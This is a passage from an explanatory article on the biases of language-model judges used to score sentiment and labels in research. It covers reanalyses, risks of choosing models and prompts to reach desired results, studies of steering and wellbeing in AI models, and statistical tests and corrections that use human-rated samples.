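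Label errors also shrink a coefficient, most of all when one label is rare. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring these errors can bias results even when accuracy is above 90%. Suppose 5% of customers write negative messages, and these customers are ten percentage points more likely to cancel their subscriptions. A judge that detects negative messages with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 would flag 14% of customers, but only about a third of those flagged would have written negative messages. The measured gap in cancellations between flagged customers and the rest would be about three points instead of ten. If half of the customers wrote negative messages, the same error rates would produce a gap of eight points.

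### Reanalyses with different models

The error model shows how a judge's errors could distort a finding, and researchers can check whether they do by repeating a published study with a model's labels in place of the human ones. Such tests matter because measurements from language models are often central to a study's analysis, while validation is inconsistent and limited, as *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, 2026) found.

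Yang and Wang used eight language models to rescore essays from a trial of a literacy program that involved 5,494 first- and second-grade students in 30 American schools. Trained people had originally scored the essays, and by their scores the program improved social studies essays by an effect size of 0.44. The models used the same marking guide. The improvement was significant with every model's scores, but the estimated effect sizes ranged from 0.19 to 0.35.

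Some of the shrinkage is expected if the effect size is in standard deviations, because random error alone shrinks it roughly in proportion to the judge's correlation with human scores. Gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation (0.73), which would imply an effect of about 0.32. But Gemma-3-27B gave the largest estimate (0.35) despite a lower correlation (0.65), whereas random error alone would have given gpt-oss-120B the larger estimate of the two. Yang and Wang suggest that a model may score essays from one group too low even if it agrees well with people overall.

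In their second reanalysis, some models reversed the original finding. The original study examined economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network, and crowdworkers labelled whether each item attributed the news to Russian officials. Officials were about 24 percentage points more likely to appear in connection with good news than bad. Some models reproduced this result, but with Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, officials were more likely to appear in connection with bad news.

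This reversal is less worrying for sentiment because attribution is a subtler task. A basic check against human labels would also have given a researcher ample warning, since pairs of annotators, including the models and the crowdworkers, disagreed on between 29% and 66% of the items. The essay trial is closer to the hotel example, because all the models led to the right general conclusion and only the size of the effect depended on which model the researcher used.

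### How often wrong labels led to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind for *Large Language Model Hacking*. The title refers to choices of model, prompt or settings that lead a researcher to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not. The team took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, on texts including tweets, party manifestos, news articles and children's essays. Eighteen models labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

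The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which compared two groups of texts. One might ask, for example, whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran one logistic regression on the human labels and another on the model's labels, and treated the human result as correct. They counted four kinds of error:

- A Type I error is a significant difference in the model's labels but not in the human labels.
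- A Type II error is a significant difference in the human labels but not in the model's labels.
- A Type S error is a significant difference in both, but in opposite directions (S stands for sign).
- A Type M error is a significant difference in both, in the same direction but of a different size (M stands for magnitude).

Their overall risk of a wrong conclusion averages the error rate when the human labels showed no significant difference (Type I) and the error rate when they did (Type II plus Type S). The 31% figure is therefore not the share of all hypotheses that led to a wrong conclusion. It also leaves out Type M errors.

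| Labels from | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random choice | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank. The Llama models' risk fell by about 14 percentage points from one billion to eight billion parameters, and by another five from eight billion to 70 billion. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by about 40% on average.

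Accurate labels did not guarantee a low risk of wrong conclusions. The risk was typically above 40% when the F1 score was below 0.5, but within a task, the correlation between F1 and wrong conclusions ranged from −0.46 to almost zero. On one task, deciding whether a child's essay mentioned being a housewife, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still carried a 50% risk. The risk depended more on the task than on accuracy. GPT-4o's risk was 2% for detecting humor, 7% for identifying economic bills and 48% for sorting tweets into policy themes. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict the risk.

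Baumann and colleagues also compared the models with simulated judges that had the same F1 but made their errors at random. On several tasks, the models led to more wrong conclusions than the simulated judges. Because F1 was held fixed, this is the most direct evidence in the study that real models make differential errors.

Wrong conclusions were most common for borderline results. When the human labels gave a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05, the risk of a Type I error approached 70%. Changing a few labels can make such a result statistically significant. The risk remained substantial for results far from the threshold, so a very small p-value from a model's labels does not prove a real difference. With enough texts, a consistent differential error will also produce a very small p-value.

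### Choosing the result

In the same study, a dishonest researcher could often have gotten a desired result by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination hid it for 98% of hypotheses and reversed it for 68%. With only the seven best models, the figures fell to 70% for false differences, 68% for hidden ones and 20% for reversed ones.

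These percentages measure how often a researcher could get a wrong result by choosing among models and prompts, not how often a typical judge errs. Eighteen models with five prompts each provide 90 attempts, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive would occur 99% of the time. The attempts in the study were not independent, since they all used the same texts, but the calculation shows why having so many choices is risky even with fairly good models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) describes the same temptation to adjust prompts and settings until the desired result appears, and proposes that researchers commit in advance to using the next model released.

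Card, in *Language Model Hacking*, considers the practice a special case of p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is significant. Baumann and colleagues distinguish the two because changing the model alters the labels, not the analysis of them. Card replies that running a language model over texts is already a form of analysis. The disagreement is mostly about terms, but Card's view implies that a researcher who tries ten prompts and reports one should disclose the other nine, just as with ten regressions.

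### How far the 31% applies

Card accepts the main finding, that conclusions vary widely with the choice of model and prompt, but questions how to interpret the error rates. The study treats the human labels as correct, although a strong model may sometimes label more accurately than a crowdworker. In such cases, the mistake would be in the original study.

Two analyses can give almost the same estimate yet fall on opposite sides of the p = 0.05 threshold. Card attributes the high risk near the threshold to this fragility more than to anything particular to language models. Baumann and colleagues' own robustness check supports part of this objection. Among GPT-4o's wrong conclusions, the model-based and human-based coefficients differed significantly in 61% of cases. In the other 39%, the supposed error may be little more than a small change near the threshold. But the coefficients also differed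 significantly in 28% of the cases counted as correct, so the threshold hides some errors and exaggerates others.

Card also doubts some of the hypotheses. About half came from information in the original datasets, such as an author's gender or party. The researchers generated the rest automatically by splitting texts at random, by length or by whether they contained a particular word. A word that defines the groups can also influence the model's labels, which makes differential error more likely. Real studies do compare texts that mention different topics or people, so these hypotheses have some relevance, but including so many of them may have raised the average risk. Card expects a large, well-known difference, such as the one between Republicans and Democrats on many issues, to be much harder to hide with a good model and a reasonable prompt.

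Card would have liked more use of the random splits, since any true difference between randomly split groups is due to chance. Random splits would make a good baseline, but they can't reveal differential error because they also leave the judge's errors unrelated to the groups. Any labels, accurate or not, should therefore produce false positives in about 5% of random splits. A much higher rate for splits by topic or author, after allowing for small real differences, would point to differential error.

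The study's estimate is probably too low because it excludes ambiguous texts. Card was surprised that annotators appeared to agree perfectly on most of the datasets. Baumann and colleagues explain in the paper that they removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so that they could treat the remaining labels as nearly free of noise. A model is likely to make the most errors on ambiguous texts, and a researcher with a new set of texts can't remove the ambiguous ones without first paying people to label them.

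The study contains little direct evidence on sentiment. The closest task was labelling the tone of 859 political advertisements as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-4o's risk on this task was 25%, somewhat below its average, and the 18 models ranged from 18% to 31%. One of the smallest models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, had the lowest risk. But the task had only 25 hypotheses, all generated automatically, so a few borderline results could easily change the ranking.

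The models are also old, and newer ones label sentiment more accurately. But *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), which included GPT-5.5-mini, found that the choice of model still affects regression coefficients unpredictably. In one of its reanalyses, generative models distorted the effect and one estimate had the wrong sign, while an older type of classifier came close to the result from human labels. In another, the models made similar errors and so gave similar estimates, which were too large. Repeating the analysis with several models would have exposed the problem in the first case but not in the second, where the agreement between models would have been falsely reassuring.

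## Sentiment judges in experiments on AI models

Researchers who study AI models often change something about a model or its prompt, then compare the average sentiment scores of the text the model writes with and without the change. These experiments are more prone to differential error than most comparisons. A hotel can renovate its rooms without affecting how guests write, but a treatment that makes a model's replies more cheerful also changes their style. The replies may become longer, more repetitive or full of exclamation marks. If the judge gives higher scores for those features than people do, the excess is the c in bτ + c.

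Related models may also fill several roles in one experiment. One model writes the example texts that define "positive", another is the subject, and a third scores the subject's replies. If all three were trained on similar text, the judge may overrate the phrases that the treatment adds, much as judges can overrate text from their own model family. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* lists "circular AI-as-judge", where a model grades itself or a related model, as a flaw in evaluations.

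### Steering a model's emotional tone

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers as it processes text. In activation steering, researchers alter these numbers while the model is writing. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) used this method to make a version of Llama 3 sound angry, disgusted, fearful, joyful, sad or surprised. They ran Reddit comments with known emotions through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion. To get a list of numbers, or vector, for a target emotion, they subtracted the average for the other emotions from the average for that emotion. They multiplied this vector by a strength between 0 and 0.35 and added the result to the model's activations.

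Earlier steering studies relied on automatic scores or illustrative examples, so it was unclear whether readers would notice a gradual change in tone. Diallo and colleagues generated texts from 19 prompts at eight strengths for each emotion. For each prompt, ten people read the texts and rated how strongly each one conveyed each of the six emotions, from 0 to 7. In total, 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings.

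The automatic emotion scores came from DistilRoBERTa, a small classifier trained to recognize emotions, rather than from a prompted language model. The study therefore does not directly test a sentiment judge, but any automatic scorer could have the same problems in this design.

| Target emotion | Human rating, unsteered | Human rating, strongest steering | Classifier's score (0–1) | r between the eight averages |
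|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.1–0.2, rising to 0.9–1.0 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.1–0.2, rising to 0.9–1.0 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | Rising to about 0.6 | 0.971 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.1–0.2, rising to 0.9–1.0 | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.05, rising to about 0.2 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | Little change | 0.157 |

For disgust and fear, the automatic scores rose more steeply than the human ratings. Human ratings of disgust rose by 59% of their scale's range, and the classifier's score rose by about 80% of its range. Diallo and colleagues suggest that people avoid the top of a scale. No average human rating exceeded 5 out of 7. The classifier also differs from human raters in returning the probability that a text belongs to each category, rather than the intensity of the emotion. A text that is mildly but unmistakably disgusted should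 therefore score near 1, while a reader might rate its intensity at 3.

The steeper rise in the classifier's scores is a problem mainly because it exceeded the rise in human ratings by more for some emotions than for others. The strongest steering raised human ratings of disgust by 4.11 points and of joy by only 1.26. The classifier's scores for the two emotions rose by similar amounts, so a researcher who had only those scores would have concluded that steering works about as well for joy as for disgust. Human ratings of joy also peaked at 4.63 and then fell to 3.83 at the highest strength, where the classifier's score was close to its maximum.

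Human ratings of anger rose by 2.19 points, but the classifier's anger score barely changed. Its disgust score for the same texts rose from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5. People also rated these texts as more disgusted and sadder, but they could give one text high ratings on several emotions. The classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so a higher disgust score leaves less for anger.

### What the correlation of 0.776 describes

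Diallo and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings, with a range of 0.157 to 0.985. These figures come from ratings of emotional intensity, although the abstract presents them as agreement on text quality. For each of the six emotions, the researchers averaged the ratings at each of the eight strengths and correlated the human averages with the automatic ones. They then took the mean of the six correlations.

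Because each human average covers 190 people and 19 prompts, the correlation mainly reflects whether both sets of scores rise with the strength of steering. Two series that both rise will usually correlate highly even if they rise quite differently. The numbers from 1 to 8 correlate at 0.98 with their squares. The 0.985 for disgust is good evidence that both sets of scores respond to steering, but it doesn't rule out an exaggerated effect or poor agreement on individual texts.

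The mean also includes surprise, which steering hardly changed, so there was little variation for the two measures to agree on. The other five correlations average 0.90. Human raters also barely agreed with each other about surprise. The reliability of their ratings was 0.05 for one rater and 0.28 for the mean of ten, compared with 0.24 to 0.43 and 0.71 to 0.87 for the other emotions. The abstract quotes only the 0.71 to 0.87 range.

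To measure text quality, the researchers asked people how comprehensible each text was and prompted the Llama model that had written the texts to rate them too. Both sets of ratings began to fall at about the same steering strength. This is some evidence that the model gave lower scores to garbled text, although Anthropic warns against the circularity of having one model write and grade the same texts.

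### An offset larger than the effect

Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tested whether six commercial models were more likely to endorse a risky decision when the user was upset. In one scenario, an office worker with 500 followers and a side income of about $75 a month planned to quit and write full-time. In the neutral condition, the user gave the facts over several messages. The distress condition used the same facts and number of messages, but the user also expressed burnout, loneliness and desperation.

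Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how strongly each model encouraged the decision, from 0 to 100. The score measures encouragement rather than sentiment, though four of the eight items in the marking guide (encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone) are close to sentiment. The average score was 18.6 in the neutral condition and 31.5 in the distress condition, an effect of 12.9 points.

Two of the study's authors also scored 72 items without knowing the condition or the model. Their scores were about 24 points higher than Gemini's, an offset nearly twice the size of the effect, but they ranked the items similarly, with a Spearman's rho of 0.70. Shin and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.80 between the two authors' average scores and Gemini's, using the consistency form, which ignores offsets.

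An offset in a judge's scores does not change the estimated effect if it is the same in both conditions. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescored all 324 conversations and gave averages of 27.9 and 41.8, both nine or ten points above Gemini's. Its estimate of the effect, 13.9 points, was therefore almost the same as Gemini's.

The human offset might differ between the conditions. If the coders scored neutral replies 30.5 points higher than Gemini did and distress replies 17.5 points higher, the average offset would still be 24, but human scores would be about 49 in both conditions and the effect would disappear. If the offset were instead larger for distress replies, Gemini would have underestimated the effect. Nothing in the study suggests that the offsets differed this much, but Shin and colleagues report only the 24-point average and did not re-estimate the effect using the coders'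 scores.

A model may sympathize with a distressed user and still advise against quitting, but the marking guide counts a supportive tone as endorsement. Raising that item alone from its lowest score to its highest adds 12.5 points, so tone could explain almost the whole effect. One example counts against this explanation, because Gemini gave a score of only 9.4 to a sympathetic reply in which Claude Opus 4.8 declined to approve the decision. Separate results for the eight items would show how much of the effect came from tone.

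Both judges were also among the six models tested, but there is no consistent sign that Gemini 2.5 Flash exaggerated the effect for Google's models. The effect in its own replies was 19.8 points when it was the judge and 13.2 when Claude was, which could reflect favouritism. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the effect was slightly larger with Claude as the judge (25.2 points) than with Gemini 2.5 Flash (22.6).

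Shin and colleagues also found that technical limits had truncated replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro in their first round of data and left some of GPT-5.5's replies empty. The scores made these two models look resistant to emotional pressure, but both showed a significant effect after the researchers fixed the settings and collected the replies again. A judge may return a plausible number for a broken reply, so researchers need to read some of the texts as well as the scores.

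### Sentiment as evidence of wellbeing

Some researchers use the sentiment of a model's replies as evidence about the model itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) studies what it calls functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others are bad. The paper does not claim that current models are conscious. Its measures of functional wellbeing include a model's choices between experiences, the model's ratings of its own happiness from 1 to 7, and the sentiment of its replies.

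The researchers obtained the choices by showing a model two conversations as if it had taken part in them and asking which had made it "more happy / less sad". They then scored each experience so that the scores best predicted the model's choices. They also optimized inputs, called euphorics, to win these comparisons. A program made euphoric images by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to strengthen the model's preference for the image. The images look like static to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas and smiling faces.

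Euphoric images also raised measures that the program had not optimized. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, reports that models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the sentiment of their open-ended replies rose by 0.48. The Center for AI Safety argues that these increases are evidence of a shared underlying construct, because the optimization used only the choices.

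The argument has some merit. Optimization tends to exploit quirks in the measure it targets. If the images had only exploited a quirk of the two-way question, they would have changed the choices but probably not the other measures. The program also never used the sentiment scores, so it could not have searched for replies that a judge would overrate.

It could still have produced such replies by accident, because the images change what models write about. The public summary from the Center for AI Safety does not say how sentiment was scored or whether the scores were checked against human raters, so the rise of 0.48 is hard to interpret. On a scale from −1 to 1, it would be about a quarter of the range, which is probably too much for judge error alone to explain. On a scale from 1 to 7, it would be 8% of the range, close to the largest difference in bias between any two of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's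 sentiment judges.

Even an accurate sentiment score for a model's text can't establish that the model enjoys what it is doing. Fortune (2026) wrote that a model given euphorics still does its job but "seems to enjoy it more". A model that processes an image as kittens and smiling faces can be expected to write about pleasant things, whether or not it enjoys the task.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines this step from text to state. In this philosophical debate, "valence" means how pleasant or unpleasant a state is for whoever is in it, not the sentiment of a text. Williams asks whether models have functional valence, that is, states that play the same role in thought and action as pleasure and displeasure, whether or not the model is conscious of them.

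Williams argues that the existing measures do not distinguish functional valence from several related states. A model might prefer one option without finding it pleasant, or judge that something is valuable without feeling anything about it, as a person can with gold. It might represent someone else's feelings, or play a character who has feelings. Asking a model which experience made it "more happy" presupposes that it can be happy, and may prompt it to play such a character.

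Any of these could change a model's choices, its ratings of its own happiness and the sentiment of its replies at the same time. The euphorics experiment therefore supports the idea of a common cause but does not identify it. The measures also agree only moderately. Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between the happiness ratings and the choices across 42 models.

In one of the studies under review, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained a small model to navigate a maze with rewarded and penalized squares, then extracted steering vectors from its activations. When they added the vector for reward, a language-model judge rated the model's answers about its own state as more positive. For Williams, more positive language is not enough to show pleasure, because pleasure motivates an agent to seek more of something and displeasure motivates it to stop or escape. The vector may only track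 how well a task is going, which a cool-headed chess player can do without feeling much pleasure.

More human raters would not answer this objection, because they too can only rate how a text comes across. Williams concludes that the evidence so far has not established functional valence in models, not that models lack it.

### Tests that measure choices

The wellbeing study also included tests that need no sentiment judge. In one, described in *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, the researchers counted how often a model chose each of four unlabelled options over 100 rounds. The options led to euphoric images, natural images the model liked, natural images it liked less, or images optimized to be as unappealing as possible. Three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

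In another test, models could end a conversation by calling a tool, and they did so more often in conversations classed as unpleasant based on their choices. This test does not use a sentiment judge, but its result has another possible explanation. Williams points out that a model may have learned that some topics are inappropriate, which could lead it both to end those conversations and to report that they made it sad.

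Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment in which the text is the same in every condition. They too relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote 448 short passages conveying positive states, such as contentment and relief, or negative ones, such as distress and dread. The researchers ran the passages through each model under test and subtracted its average activations for the negative passages from those for the positive ones to get a steering vector. Claude also rated the steered models' text from −3 to 3. If the vector made a model write in Claude's idea of a positive style, Claude might overrate the result.

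In each session, a model wrote six passages about being in each of two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers steered it while it processed and wrote about one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. More positive steering led to higher sentiment ratings from Claude and made the model more likely to choose the steered zone.

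How much the ratings changed depends on the judge, here Claude, but the direction of the change is hardly in doubt. Under negative steering, a model described its zone as "downright terrifying", while under positive steering it wrote about birdsong and a babbling brook. A larger problem is that the model could read these passages when it chose between zones, so it might have picked the one with the nicer description even if the steering itself had no lasting effect.

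Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a second version, in which the model wrote every passage without steering. They then processed the same text again at several strengths of steering, which they applied only to the passages about one zone. A language model stores intermediate calculations from the text it has already processed, in what researchers call the KV cache. When the model made its choice, steering was off and this stored record was the only difference between the conditions. The outcome was the choice margin:

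choice margin = log(probability of choosing the steered zone) − log(probability of choosing the other zone)

With natural logarithms, a margin of 0 means no preference, and a margin of 0.69 means the model is twice as likely to choose the steered zone. The researchers subtracted the margin for the same text without steering, which removed any preference caused by the zones' names or descriptions.

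Judge error can't create an effect in this design because the words are identical at every steering strength and the outcome comes from the model's own probabilities. In OLMo-2-32B, the main model in the study, the margin rose steadily as the steering became more positive. Berg and Kaiser found robust effects in five of the seven models they tested. Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. This suggests that steering changed the model's preference rather than just making it more likely to name the steered zone.

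Claude still has some influence, because its passages define the vector. If the positive passages also mentioned food more often than the negative ones, for instance, the vector would partly represent food. The researchers built other vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, and these had smaller effects on choice in the five models. This makes it less likely that any meaningful vector would have worked, but it doesn't prove that Claude's two sets of passages differed only in valence. The researchers also chose a maximum steering strength at which the text stayed coherent and its valence detectably shifted. A mistake in choosing that strength could have made the effects larger or smaller, but it would not have created a preference for the positively steered zone.

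Fixing the text does not fully answer Williams's objection either. In a variation with three of the models, the passages described visits by a person called Maya instead of by the model. Steering those passages moved the models' own choices by 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering passages about their own visits. The models therefore seem to have treated the zone as good or bad regardless of who had visited it, which may be closer to a value judgement than to a pleasant or unpleasant state of their own.

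The last experiment by Berg and Kaiser comes closer to the escape behaviour that Williams considers characteristic of displeasure. They gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed the steering from its next response, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random vectors. In one of these turns, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences, a sentence that a sentiment judge would probably score as neutral. But the researchers tested only one model. They also did not hold the text fixed this time, so the model may have been reacting to the negative text it had just written.

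## Testing and correcting a judge with a sample of human ratings

Few studies can avoid a sentiment judge by measuring choices, as the zone experiments on AI models did, but most can pay people to rate some of the texts that the judge rates. Researchers can use this human-rated sample to test whether the judge is an acceptable substitute for a human rater, and to estimate the judge's errors and correct the result for them. The correction matters more than the test, because a judge that passes the test can still distort a comparison.

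### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out a procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace human raters. At least three people rate the same randomly chosen texts, and the judge rates them too. The researcher then follows these steps:

1. Leave out one rater. For each text, measure how far that rater's score is from the remaining raters' scores, and how far the judge's score is from them.
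2. Find the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the rater's share, because human ratings cost more. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with an adjustment for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

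Suppose three people give the sentence about the late train 5, 5 and 6, and the judge gives it 5.5. If we leave out the person who answered 6, the judge is half a point from both remaining scores and that person is a full point away, so the judge is closer. The judge is also closer in the other two comparisons, because its compromise score is within half a point of every rating. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always returned the raters' mean would never lose a comparison.

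The size of the allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose that over 100 texts the judge is at least as close as one rater on 58, and the rater is at least as close as the judge on 57. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge's 58% has to be significantly higher than 47%, and it isn't (p is about 0.12). With an allowance of 0.2, it has to be significantly higher than 37%, and it is (p is about 0.01).

Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.1 when the raters are crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. On their data, nearly every model passed with an allowance above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. A researcher should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results. The test needs at least 30 texts, and 50 to 100 were usually enough with an allowance of 0.2, or 100 to 150 with 0.1.

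Six models from 2024 took the test on ten datasets, two of which recorded sentiment in restaurant reviews. All six passed at inferring a review's star rating, and five passed at labelling sentiment towards aspects of the restaurant. GPT-4o won against nine of the ten crowdworkers in both tasks. With basic prompts, no model passed at judging the quality of summaries or chatbot conversations.

The test requires the same people to rate many of the same texts, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of texts with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. If alpha among the people is 0.60, for example, disagreement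 is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

In simulations with 200 texts, this version accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 texts, it accepted 88% of the more accurate judges. On real data, 18 models passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations, even with each model's best prompt. All 11 models that rated restaurant reviews passed, and replacing a person with any of them raised alpha from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79. Sentiment in reviews again seems to be one of the easier tasks, although both studies used the same collection of reviews, which had been public since 2022.

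### What a pass does not guarantee

Both tests compare the judge with the particular people who rated the sample, so careless raters make the tests easier to pass. Omar and colleagues found that a simulated judge that answered at random could pass when alpha among the raters was below 0.1. They recommend using their test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

A judge can also pass by giving nearly everything the same score. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, people rated summaries for consistency with the original article, and 89% of their ratings were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B also gave mostly fives and passed, while models that used the scale more evenly failed. Across all the qualities rated in that dataset, Mistral's scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.12. A sentiment judge that called nearly every text neutral could pass in the same way.

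A judge that passes with one group of raters may fail with another. Four models passed Omar and colleagues' test on the safety of chatbot conversations when all the raters were pooled. When the researchers tested these models against each of 13 demographic groups separately, only one passed with every group. The other three failed with the Latinx raters.

For a study that compares conditions, the main limitation of the test is that a judge can pass despite differential error. In the hotel example, a judge that scored reviews from after the renovation 0.3 points too low reversed the finding. With random error and compression included, its scores for those reviews would typically be about 0.5 points from true sentiment. A single human rater's scores would be about 0.7 points away, if raters are as reliable as those in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. The judge would therefore be closer to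 true sentiment than most people on most texts, and would pass easily despite giving the wrong answer about the renovation.

### Correcting an average

A random human-rated sample shows how far the judge is off on average, and the researcher can adjust for that:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all the texts + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the human-rated sample

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The formula needs no assumption about why the judge errs. For example, a random sample will contain sarcastic texts in about the same proportion as the full set, so if the judge misses sarcasm, the average gap will include those errors.

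The sample has to cover each condition separately. In one version of the hotel example, the judge's averages were 3.935 for the earlier reviews and 4.265 for the later ones, while the human averages were 4.0 and 4.2. If the researcher pools the two human-rated samples, the average gap between the judge and the human raters is zero, so the judge's estimate of the effect stays at 0.33. If people rate only the earlier reviews, the researcher adds 0.065 to both averages and the estimate is still 0.33. Correcting each condition separately gives averages of 4.0 and 4.2, and an effect of 0.2.

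In practice each correction is itself an estimate, so the result has a margin of error. Suppose people rate 200 reviews from each condition and the judge also rates 5,000 others from each. As before, human scores have a standard deviation of 1.8, the judge's scores rise by 0.9 for each human point, and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. Using the human ratings alone, the standard error of the difference between conditions is:

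√(2 × 1.8² ÷ 200) = 0.18

The judge's scores again have a variance of 2.78. The gaps between human and judge vary much less, with a variance of 0.1² × 1.8² + 0.4², or 0.19. If the judge's mean covers only the 5,000 other reviews, the standard error of the corrected difference is:

√(2 × (2.78 ÷ 5,000 + 0.19 ÷ 200)) = 0.055

Without the judge, people would have to rate about 2,130 reviews per condition to reach the same precision. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human-rated reviews, so the standard error would fall only to 0.044 even if the judge rated an unlimited number of other reviews.

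### How the gain shrinks with a worse judge

A less accurate judge makes the gaps more variable and the correction less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that multiplies the judge's scores by a weight, λ, wherever they appear:

corrected mean = λ × judge's mean on the other texts + mean of (human score − λ × judge's score) on the human-rated sample

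A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. Any weight fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, so the researcher can choose the one with the smallest standard error. The table repeats the hotel calculation with larger random errors. The last column shows how many reviews per condition people would have to rate, without a judge, to match the best-weight result.

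| SD of judge's random errors | Correlation with human scores | Standard error, weight 1 | Standard error, best weight | Equivalent human-rated reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 2,130 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.109 | 0.099 | 660 |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.187 | 0.136 | 350 |
| 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.258 | 0.152 | 280 |

When the correlation is 0.67, the plain correction is slightly worse than human ratings alone, which have a standard error of 0.18. With the best weight, about 0.48, the judge is still useful, but far less so than before.

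The correlation within each condition of the study matters, not the one in a published validation. If all the reviews were mild, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the human scores, the same judge would correlate 0.67 with people. With the judge's scores added, 200 human-rated reviews would then be equivalent to 350 instead of 2,130.

The correction needs only a precise average, not a precise score for each text, so one rating on each of many texts works better than ten ratings on each of a few. Suppose single ratings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.73, as in the earlier calculations, and the researcher can collect 2,000 ratings per condition. The average gap has a standard error of 0.035 with ten ratings on each of 200 reviews, and 0.019 with one rating on each of 2,000. The raters have to be spread at random over both conditions, because a harsh rater who happened to see more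 of the later reviews would create a new differential error. Estimating reliability or running the replacement test still requires a smaller set of texts with several ratings each.

### Choosing which texts people rate

Researchers may want people to rate more of the texts that the judge is likely to get wrong. A plain average of the gaps would then exaggerate the judge's errors. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, solves this by weighting each human rating by how likely its text was to be selected. In simplified form, every text gets a corrected score:

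- If no person rated the text, its corrected score is the judge's score.
- If a person rated it, its corrected score is the judge's score + (human score − judge's score) ÷ probability of selection.

Suppose people rate 200 of 5,200 reviews, so each review has a 1 in 26 chance of selection. If the judge gives one of these reviews 5.5 and people give it 5.1, the corrected score is 5.5 − 26 × (5.5 − 5.1), or −4.9. No single review could receive that score, but this one also stands in for 25 others that nobody rated, and the average over all 5,200 is right. When every review has the same chance of selection, this average equals the prediction-powered estimate with a weight of 1. If the researcher samples possibly sarcastic reviews at 1 in 5 and the rest at 1 in 50, the multipliers become 5 and 50.

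The full method usually replaces the judge's score with a prediction of the human score from a statistical model trained on the human-rated sample. The researcher must know each text's probability of being selected for human rating, and none of these probabilities can be zero. Convenience samples, such as the first 200 reviews or those that raters found interesting, don't qualify. Researchers can also use the corrected scores as the outcome in a regression.

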